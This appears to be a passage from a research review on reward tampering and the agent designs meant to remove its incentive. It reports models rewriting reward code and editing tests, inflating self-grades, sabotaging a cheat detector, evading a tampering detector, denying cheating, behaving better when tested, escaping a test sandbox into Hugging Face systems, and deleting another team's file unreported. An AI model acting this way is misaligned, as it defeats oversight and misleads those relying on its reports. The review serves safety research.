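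By the end of training, these agents were acting almost at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. An agent acting purely by chance would press reset on 14 per cent of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent when their needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when their needs grew fast. Unlike Olds's rats with their lever, neither group pressed reset constantly. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper.

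Cohen predicts a different failure, in which an agent tampers because it has worked out that tampering yields more reward than honest work. Metoyer's agents failed to complete the task even though completing it would have yielded more. Someone analyzing the incentives would have judged this reward safe, but training with it failed.

#### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed cost from the reward for every press, using slow growth with normalisation on.

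| Cost per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

On a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode, but all 20 solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that only three would.

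Without the satisfaction reward, the agent solved 11 of 20 runs in this setting. With the reward, it solved all 20 when there was no reset, but only one when there was a free reset. With a free reset, the satisfaction reward hurt performance because the agent could produce it by itself.

The penalty works because the reset can't affect it. Metoyer's program detects each press and subtracts the penalty from a part of the reward that doesn't depend on the needs. Such a penalty, like a deduction for energy use, would deter Cohen's agent only if the designers kept some part of the delivery process beyond the agent's control.

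The same experiments also produced ordinary gaming. In runs without the reset, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This is gaming because the pick-ups were real and the program counted them correctly. No agent did it when the needs grew at 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. It was also a bad policy. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the agents that did this averaged a discounted total of about −0.94, because their other two needs went unmet. In the second task, agents tried this early in training, but almost all of them stopped.

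### When a language model marks its own work

Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, start from a condition under which tampering always pays. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some action produces an observed reward of 1 in every state. Suppose also that no task-focused action can earn more than $r$ on average, where $r$ is less than 1. An agent that always tampers collects $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it instead does one step of honest work and then behaves as well as possible, it gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

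$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r,$$

which is positive for every $\gamma$, including 0.

Putting the card in front of the camera became worthwhile only beyond a certain horizon, because it took a step that earned no reward. Africa and Ting's tampering action is always available and sacrifices no reward, so even the most myopic agent should take it. This mathematical result follows almost directly from its assumptions. It is mainly useful as a description of one common set-up, in which a model produces an answer and a grade for it, and the grade becomes the reward. A model that is sometimes wrong can then always get more reward by giving itself full marks.

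To test this, they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, it only answered, and its reward was the true score. In the second, it also graded itself, but the reward was still the true score. In the third, its own grade was the reward.

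Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward was the true score and Llama did not grade itself, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

| Task | Inflation when the grade has no effect | Inflation when the grade is the reward |
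|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.55 | about 0.92 |
| Film reviews | about zero or below | about 0.20 |

Models of this size overrate their summaries even without an incentive, which accounts for more than half of the inflation on summaries. Using the grade as the reward added about 0.37. Some of that increase probably comes from lower accuracy rather than higher grades, because either one raises the measure.

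The low accuracy is also to be expected, because when the grade is the reward, a good answer doesn't increase the reward and training doesn't improve the answers. Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can inflate its grades and continue to do the task.

This is wireheading under Africa and Ting's definition, because the model sets the observed reward directly. It is a weak example of tampering, though, because the designers gave the model the job of producing the reward, and replacing its grade with the true score largely solved the problem. Neither model needed a concept of reward to learn this, since policy-gradient training makes any highly rewarded output more likely. Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

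### Language models that can reach their reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a choice closer to Cohen's. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with agreeing with a user's political opinions and later including altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In a final test that was not part of training, the model could edit the code that computed its reward.

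After training on the full series, the model rewrote its reward 45 times in 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of these cases, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts.

This behaviour meets every definition of reward-function tampering in use, and the model had not been trained to do it. But the rate was very low, and the researchers had rewarded milder forms of cheating at every earlier stage and placed the reward code where the model would find it. The experiment shows that a model trained on milder cheating can go on to tamper with its reward function. It gives little idea of how often this would happen in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to cheat.

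In November 2025, Anthropic reported a related experiment using coding tasks from its own production training. Its researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat on such tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning to tasks where the cheats worked. Some cheats made the test program report success whatever the code did, which is again tampering with the reward function. As the model learned to cheat, it did worse on all six of the team's measures of misalignment. This didn't happen in a comparison run that used the same tasks but discouraged cheating.

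When the researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it deliberately made the tool less effective in 12 per cent of attempts. This is directly relevant to the delivery of rewards, because such a tool could help decide which behaviour earns reward in future training. However, the model had learned the original cheats from documents, so the experiment is better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how a system discovers it.

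#### Separating edited tests from memorised answers

Many later studies use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems that makes it possible to separate the two. An agent can cheat by writing the expected answers into its program, which is gaming, or by editing the test files, which is tampering. Gabor and colleagues look for cheating with tests hidden from the agent, a language model that reads the solution, and a check for changes to the test files, which is the only method specific to tampering. The language model recognised clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little.

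The amount of cheating researchers find also depends on how they search for it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two methods. On tasks with open-ended scores, METR's staff first looked at runs of OpenAI's o3 with suspiciously high scores and found cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every run in those families and found far more cheating, much of it in failed attempts that a count of successful cheating would have missed. On tasks where scores could not exceed 1, they used a second model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

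### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test places 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Gray Swan reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

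In press coverage, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent each, Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives 14.1 per cent for the older Claude Opus 5, so the low figures apply to Anthropic's latest models, not to everything the company has released. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it can be distinguished from Grok 4.7 but not ranked confidently against models with similar figures.

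According to Faisal, Gray Swan's rates include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The deletion did free up space, so by the changed-link test this is gaming.

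Other recent tests found much more cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) reported in May that every frontier model tried in eight settings, some unrelated to coding, exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring. Grok 4 did so most and Claude models least, which roughly matches Gray Swan's ranking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and points out that cheating can make a model appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most denied it when asked.

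How often agents cheat also depends on what they have seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Before seeing anyone else's work, 33 per cent of agents cheated when told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. They may have taken that instruction partly as permission. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

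The cheating also carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid defines cheating as passing an automated check dishonestly, which can include both gaming and tampering. The results are still a problem for any plan to have AI systems monitor one another, because a system that sees a cheat may copy it.

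#### Do models behave better because they recognise the test?

A low rate of cheating in a published test could mean that a model rarely cheats, or that it behaves well when it thinks it is being studied. The blogger peralice (2026) examined this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

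On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both. Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its own solutions, so peralice at first mistook real cheating for grader errors. The work took a few days and covered a small number of tasks, and peralice calls it very tentative. Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than its predecessor, so some of the improvement may be real. But the size of the effect is a good reason not to take 4.1 per cent as the rate in ordinary use.

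### A planner that works out its own delivery process

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI left the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents can evidently go well beyond their assigned task for a score. But the incident was an accident rather than a controlled experiment, and it involved the score on a single test, so it is poor evidence about whether such agents would try to secure their reward over the long term.

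None of the experiments tests the kind of agent in Cohen's argument, which has only its own history to learn from, can't tell whether its reward depends on the box or the camera, and plans far enough ahead to find out. Metoyer's agents could choose the reset as one of seven actions at every step, so they could discover its effect by trying it at random. Africa and Ting's models gave themselves grades because the prompt asked for them, and Denison and colleagues gave their model access to the reward code. The horizons were also short, ranging from a single answer to an episode of 640 steps.

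A closer test would train an agent whose reward always passes through a link, such as a simulated camera, that nothing disturbs during training. The agent would then get its first chance to interfere with the link, at a small loss of reward. If Cohen is right, a capable planner should try it, should be more willing to try the longer its planning horizon, and should change its behaviour after one success. A system with only trained habits should give the link no more attention than anything else in the room. Language models are poorly suited to this test because they have already read about cameras, graders and reward tampering, so researchers would struggle to tell whether a model had inferred how its reward is delivered or remembered the idea from a text.

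## Agent designs meant to remove the incentive

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, so his argument doesn't apply to a design that makes one of them false. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that inventing idealised agents of this kind is the most promising way to find new ideas for AI safety. Some designs change what the agent evaluates, so that it gains nothing from a false reward. In others, the agent still pursues reward, but the design limits how far ahead it plans or what it will try.

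### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary agent can gain by rewriting its reward function, because the new function will score everything that happens afterwards. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could change any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent simulate the future and score it with the reward function it has now. At step $k$ the agent maximises

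$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t).$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. The first sum never includes a rewritten function, so the high scores that function would give do not affect the agent's decision whether to rewrite.

The agent may still act on a different reward function later, if its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues show why this matters using the rocks and diamonds grid with changeable reward parameters, which holds one diamond and two rocks. The initial reward function wrongly gives 1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. A user on the square directly below the agent's starting square corrects both values if the agent passes through the user's square. The agent can also flip either value itself.

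The table gives the reward per step once each agent has finished moving things, assuming that the goal area has room for everything.

| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Makes both values +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses today's function and plans around future changes to it | Avoids the user and brings the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses today's function and ignores future changes to it | Passes the user and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |

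The second agent predicts that after a correction it would bring the diamond and keep the rocks out. Its current reward function scores that outcome at −1, so the agent walks around the user to avoid being corrected. It does not rewrite the reward function on its own.

The third agent plans as if it will always use its current reward function. Meeting the user doesn't change the score it predicts for its plan, so it has no reason to take a detour around the user. It takes the direct route and meets the user, who corrects the function. The agent then makes a new plan. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents like this one, and that some variants of Sarsa may produce agents like the second.

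The third agent's good behaviour depends partly on where the user stands. It is indifferent to correction and won't seek it, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would bring the rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's correction as evidence about it. That agent would visit the user first. But its designers have to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and the agent might go too far in search of evidence, for example by forcibly interrogating the user.

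Cohen has a more basic worry about inverse reinforcement learning, a related method in which an agent infers a person's goal from recordings of the person's actions. A machine delivers these recordings to the agent. The person may have acted to make the world better, or to get human-like actions entered into the machine. The recordings fit both explanations, and an agent that believed the second would take over the machine. Cohen thinks an agent might find this version of the proximal model less plausible than the one about reward.

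Current-reward-function optimisation assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent may want to alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. The method also assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. For the agent that plans around future changes, the function must also carry no information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

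None of this prevents input tampering. When the reward function works from observations, the agent scores a future step by

$$R\big(O(S_t;\Theta_t);\,\Theta^R_k\big).$$

The design fixes $\Theta^R_k$, but $\Theta_t$, the viewing conditions, can still change. In Cohen's example, the agent predicts the image the camera will record with a card in front of it, runs today's digit-reading program on that image, and gets a 1.

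The design also requires a reward function that the agent can run on imagined futures. If the reward comes from a person at a keyboard, the agent has to learn a model of what that person will type. The model could represent the person's opinion or the keystrokes, which is again the choice between the distal and proximal models.

### Scoring what the agent believes

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the reward is $R(B_t;\Theta^R)$, where $B_t$ is the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses to predict its next observation.

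Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent considers covering the camera with a card that reads 1. The agent predicts that the camera will record a 1, but that it will still believe the box shows 0.4 because it will remember putting up the card. The reward depends on the agent's estimate of the number on the box, so covering the camera earns 0.4 and no longer increases the reward.

This works only if the reward function reads the estimate correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. In a neural network, the belief state may be a long list of unlabelled numbers. If the reward function misreads some belief states,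 the agent can game it by getting into them.

The belief state also has to contain the estimate. A model trained to predict observations needs to keep track of the box only if the box will affect later observations. On the grid with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view by adding a fifth fake, so the position of the real diamond still matters for predicting later pictures. If a card stayed in front of Cohen's camera forever and the agent had no other view of the box, remembering the box would not improve its predictions.

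Even when the agent's estimate is readable, a reward based on it can give the agent an incentive to learn less. Suppose the reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at least 90 per cent sure that the diamond is in the goal area, and the agent is now 50 per cent sure. A thorough inspection would tell the agent whether the diamond is there, so it would earn the reward with probability 50 per cent. A vaguer inspection might leave the agent 90 per cent sure with probability 5/9 (about 56 per cent) and certain that the diamond is missing with probability 4/9. The agent therefore prefers the vaguer inspection. A reward equal to the agent's probability that the diamond is there avoids the problem, because neither inspection changes that probability on average.

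Designers can combine belief-based reward with current-reward-function optimisation. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, an agent that uses both and ignores future changes has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or its input. The designers would still have to write a reward function that describes the task.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

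Both of those designs need an agent that plans with a model of the world. An agent trained by policy gradients may have no such model, and its tampering can become more common simply because training reinforces any action followed by a high reward. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prevent this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by changing which action the feedback is about.

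At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. The supervisor's approval of the query updates the policy, while the executed action receives no feedback.

Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor gives an approval of 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the approval the agent receives at that step.

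| Which action the feedback is about | Average feedback for working | Average feedback for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent takes | 1 | 10 |
| A query drawn independently | 6 | 5 |

With independent queries, the agent is tampering half the time whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both columns. Working stays ahead by 1, as the supervisor intended. Adding the same amount to every query has no average effect on a policy-gradient update, because the probabilities of the actions must add up to 1.

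The proof covers corruption that adds the same amount to every query. A card that always reads 1 replaces the feedback rather than adding to it, but similar reasoning applies. If the card is up half the time, independently of the query, the average feedback becomes 1 for working and 0.5 for tampering, so working still scores higher, though by less. If the card were always up, the agent would stop learning.

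The agent tries to maximise only the next approval, so it lacks the long horizon that Cohen's argument requires. The supervisor has to do the long-range planning instead, by judging each action on its long-term consequences.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab and stored the feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door and reach an apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

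| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, not sent through the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward, sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
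| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent probably comes from accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from switching to approval, which has a one-step horizon. Without decoupling, though, agents still threw a block when they came across one on the way to an apple.

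A more obvious remedy, penalising an agent when a detector finds tampering, can teach the agent to evade the detector. The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering, and it detected every case when the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50 per cent. This agent learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time, and it tampered without ending the episode 46 per cent of the time.

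Decoupling can fail when an action raises the feedback only for queries about itself, which Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandising action. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, queries about tampering receive an average of 5 and queries about working receive 1, so training reinforces tampering. If it tampers only 1 per cent of the time, the average for queries about tampering falls to 0.1, and training reinforces working. Decoupling is therefore safer for an agent that rarely tampers to begin with.

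The experiment also avoided the need for human feedback by having a program with access to the true rewards supply the approval over roughly 100 million steps. People would have to rate actions accurately without ever seeing the results.

### A short horizon in a sealed room

In Cohen's own designs, the agent still seeks reward. The simplest design gives it a short horizon. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent that seeks only the next hour's reward would take over the world, because it would have so little time to do so.

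However, something has to measure the hour, and if a signal from a timer ends it, the agent could break the timer so that the signal never comes. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per minute, so an hour without tampering is worth 36. If it can disable the timer in half an hour and then work for the remaining 23.5 hours of the day, it collects 846. Cohen concludes that designers choosing a horizon should consider how long the agent would need to break the timer rather than to conquer the world.

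Cohen and colleagues designed a sealed room whose door marks the end of the agent's horizon. The agent can only display text to the operator, who is locked in with it and replies with text and a reward. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent receives 0 for every remaining step. An agent that had been earning 0.6 per step with 80 steps left would lose a total reward of 48. Episodes also have a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door locks again.

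The operator gives every reward the agent cares about before the agent's words can affect anything outside. The agent can't take lasting control of the delivery process within the episode, so Cohen's fifth assumption is false. In older proposals to confine an AI system, by contrast, the person it talked to was outside and could act on its behalf while it was still running.

Even if the first four assumptions hold, the agent might deceive or flatter the operator into typing a 1. Cohen calls this bad but not a disaster, because the damage would be limited to the operator's brain and the developers could adjust the system until it produced something useful.

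The design depends on the room being secure. Cohen suggests adding sensors that end the episode at the first sign of a leak. The computer would have no outside connection and would run a formally verified operating system. The agent also has to believe that the outside world can't affect its current rewards, and the prior that penalizes memory use is meant to produce that belief.

An agent with a short horizon can still learn from all its earlier episodes, even though it doesn't optimize for reward in later ones. The main drawback is that it can contribute only through what the operator understands, so it can explain how to improve a factory but can't run one.

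### Assuming the worst

An agent that acts directly in the world over a long period needs some other restraint. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes one that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It judges each policy by the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and follows the policy with the best worst case:

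$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent kept, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward from policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. Suppose the agent has three models that all predict a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work but predict different rewards for covering the camera.

| Model | Probability | Reward per step for covering the camera |
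|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the camera | 0.7 | 1 |
| Reward depends on the box, whose number falls if the agent neglects its work | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| People shut the agent down | 0.1 | 0 |

An ordinary agent expects 0.78 from covering the camera, so it covers it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.8$ keeps the first two models, which give a worst case of 0.4 for covering the camera, so it continues working. With $\beta = 0.6$, it keeps only the first model and covers the camera. The designers therefore have to set $\beta$ high enough to include the second model.

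Cohen designed this agent to violate his second assumption. It gives no weight to what it might learn from an experiment if a plausible model predicts that the experiment will go badly. Unlike an agent with a dogmatic prior, it doesn't have to think that punishment is likely, and nobody has to write a good policy for it in advance.

The agent needs a mentor because an agent that avoided everything new would never learn much. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would collect. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent gradually learns that the mentor's actions are harmless.

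Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the rate at which it asks for help falls toward zero. They also prove that, for any event up to a chosen level of complexity, the designers can set $\beta$ so that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to be able to define the event. The mentor might still cause it, and the guarantee doesn't stop the agent from causing it once it has already happened.

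The fully general agent would require far too much computation to run. Cohen points to RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, as a practical version. One neural network is trained to choose actions that maximise reward, while another, which models the world, is trained to minimise that reward while still fitting past data. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman, but RAMBO's creators tested it on learning from fixed datasets, not on tampering.

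### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) proposes a simpler way to produce the same kind of caution. The agent's real rewards stay between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. The agent maximises expected reward in the usual way, averaging over all its models. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, a new scheme can raise its reward only slightly but, under its prior, could lower it a great deal.

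Before each action, the agent calculates the value of its best plan. If the value is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor chooses the action. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often but for longer each time, so that the agent can learn from them.

A small fear is enough to trigger the handover. If the agent thinks that with probability $q$ every reward from now on will be $-L$, then the value of its best plan is at most

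$$(1-q) - qL = 1 - (L+1)q,$$

which is −1 or lower once $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a chance of 0.2 per cent suffices.

The fear comes from the agent's prior, which includes every environment that a computer program could produce. Some of these are normal until a certain event, after which the reward is $-L$ forever. Before the event, such an environment matches a normal one, so experience can't rule it out, just as ordinary data can't separate the distal and proximal models. The prior gives such an environment more weight if a shorter program can identify the moment of change. A short program can detect the first time something striking happens, but most moments in an ordinary day are harder to single out.

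Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never triggers an event $E$ before a mentor does, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}.$$

$K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise $E$ from the agent's history, and $C$ is a constant. If covering the camera is simple enough in this sense and no mentor ever does it, the agent won't do it either. The paper also proves that, for any fixed margin, the share of steps at which the agent does worse than its best mentor by more than that margin shrinks to zero. The 2020 paper had one mentor and no such rate, and its safety guarantee was weaker in more complex environments.

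Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an $L$ about a million times larger. A larger $L$ makes the agent hand over more readily.

The mentors would also be busy for a long time. In the schedule used for the proof, a mentor takes over at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, mentors are in charge about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth, which comes after 32 years at one step per second. A practical version might need much less help, but nobody has built one, and the ideal agent is not computable.

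The agent doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it may also avoid achievements that are beyond its mentors. Finally, Ebtekar and Cohen worry that it could build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The theorem rules this out only if a short enough program could recognise the step that creates such a successor.

### Staying close to human behaviour

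Cohen would prefer that developers use none of his designs and keep to imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. Such a system isn't trying to get reward, so the argument that an agent would interfere with its reward doesn't apply. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an egregious prediction error. Cohen acknowledges that some safety researchers doubt that advanced imitators would be safe, but their arguments don't convince him.

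An exact imitator can do only what people do. Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation allows some improvement by having the system imitate only a person's unusually good results, for example the best tenth of what the person would do. Cohen thinks that, with a perfect model of human behaviour, a system could imitate the best trillionth and be very useful while remaining unlikely to take over the world.

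In an unfamiliar situation, a learned model of human behaviour might give a one-in-a-million chance to an action that no person would take, because it can't rule the action out. The highest-reward trillionth of its predictions can then consist entirely of such actions, and a system that picks from that trillionth is in effect maximising reward.

Developers of language models use a milder version of the same idea. They train the model for reward but penalise it for moving away from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which for a single choice is

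$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ now stands for the base model. If the base model gives some behaviour a probability of $p$, always behaving that way costs $\ln(1/p)$, measured in units called nats. A budget of 10 nats is enough to adopt a behaviour that the base model shows once in about 22,000 cases, and 20 nats is enough for one in 485 million.

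*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty may do little to restrain an advanced agent if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave the same way until some simple event happens for the first time, and from then on maximise the agent's reward. Both hypotheses fit the past data equally well, so the imitator must give the second at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, where $\Delta$ is its extra length in bits. An agent can wait for such an event and then maximise reward, incurring a penalty that depends mainly on $\Delta$, however well the people in the data behaved.

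More data hardly helps. A longer history already contains the simplest events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

#### The silent teacher

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral, as the agent and gave it a total KL budget for each conversation. The agent wrote a teacher's lines, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote a student's. Another program rated how positive each student reply was, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

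With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the likely continuation and used very little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent's behaviour shifted in the same direction, but less successfully. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time.

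The result is gaming, not tampering, because the replies really were empty and the rating program scored them as usual. It supports one part of the theory, that an agent can accept a small one-time loss to switch to a simple behaviour that people would almost never show. The experiment didn't test whether reward-maximising policies are generally simple. It used few training runs, and the researchers discarded one that had not learned to collect much reward.

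#### An imitator that asks for help

The same paper proposes a pessimistic imitator in place of the ordinary one. Where several plausible models of a person disagree about the probability of an action, the pessimistic imitator uses the lowest. Suppose one model assigns 2 per cent to silence and 98 per cent to speaking, and another assigns 0 to silence and 100 per cent to speaking. The imitator then never chooses silence, speaks in 98 per cent of cases, and asks a person what to do in the remaining 2 per cent.

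An action with a probability of 0 has an infinite KL penalty, so no finite limit on the penalty allows it. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a penalty based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person's actual behaviour. The imitator's requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody has a practical way to build this imitator. Cohen and colleagues think comparing several trained models may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

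Golden Handcuffs offers a later answer to the same problem. Ebtekar and Cohen apply their theorem to the event that the agent does something none of its mentors would ever do. If $L$ is large enough, the agent never does this, even though it maximises reward whenever no mentor is in control. But a program has to contain a description of the mentors to recognise this event. The method could suit mentors that are short programs, but a description of a human would probably be so long that $L$ would have to be absurdly large.

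### What each design costs in usefulness

Developers are unlikely to adopt a safe agent that can't do what they want from it, and these designs give up very different things.

| Design | What people have to supply | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | A reward function that the agent can run on imagined futures | Learn its goal simply by receiving reward |
| Belief-based reward | A reliable way to read the agent's beliefs | Earn reward for results it can't confirm |
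| Decoupled approval | Ratings of actions, including ones not taken | Pursue good plans that its supervisor doesn't recognise |
| Sealed room | A secure room, an operator and a mentor | Act directly on the outside world |
| Pessimism or Golden Handcuffs | A mentor who is always safe | Be the first to do something, even when it would help |
| Imitation | Examples of human behaviour | Do much better than people |
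| Penalty based on a pessimistic imitator | Examples of human behaviour and someone to answer questions | Use methods that people would never use |

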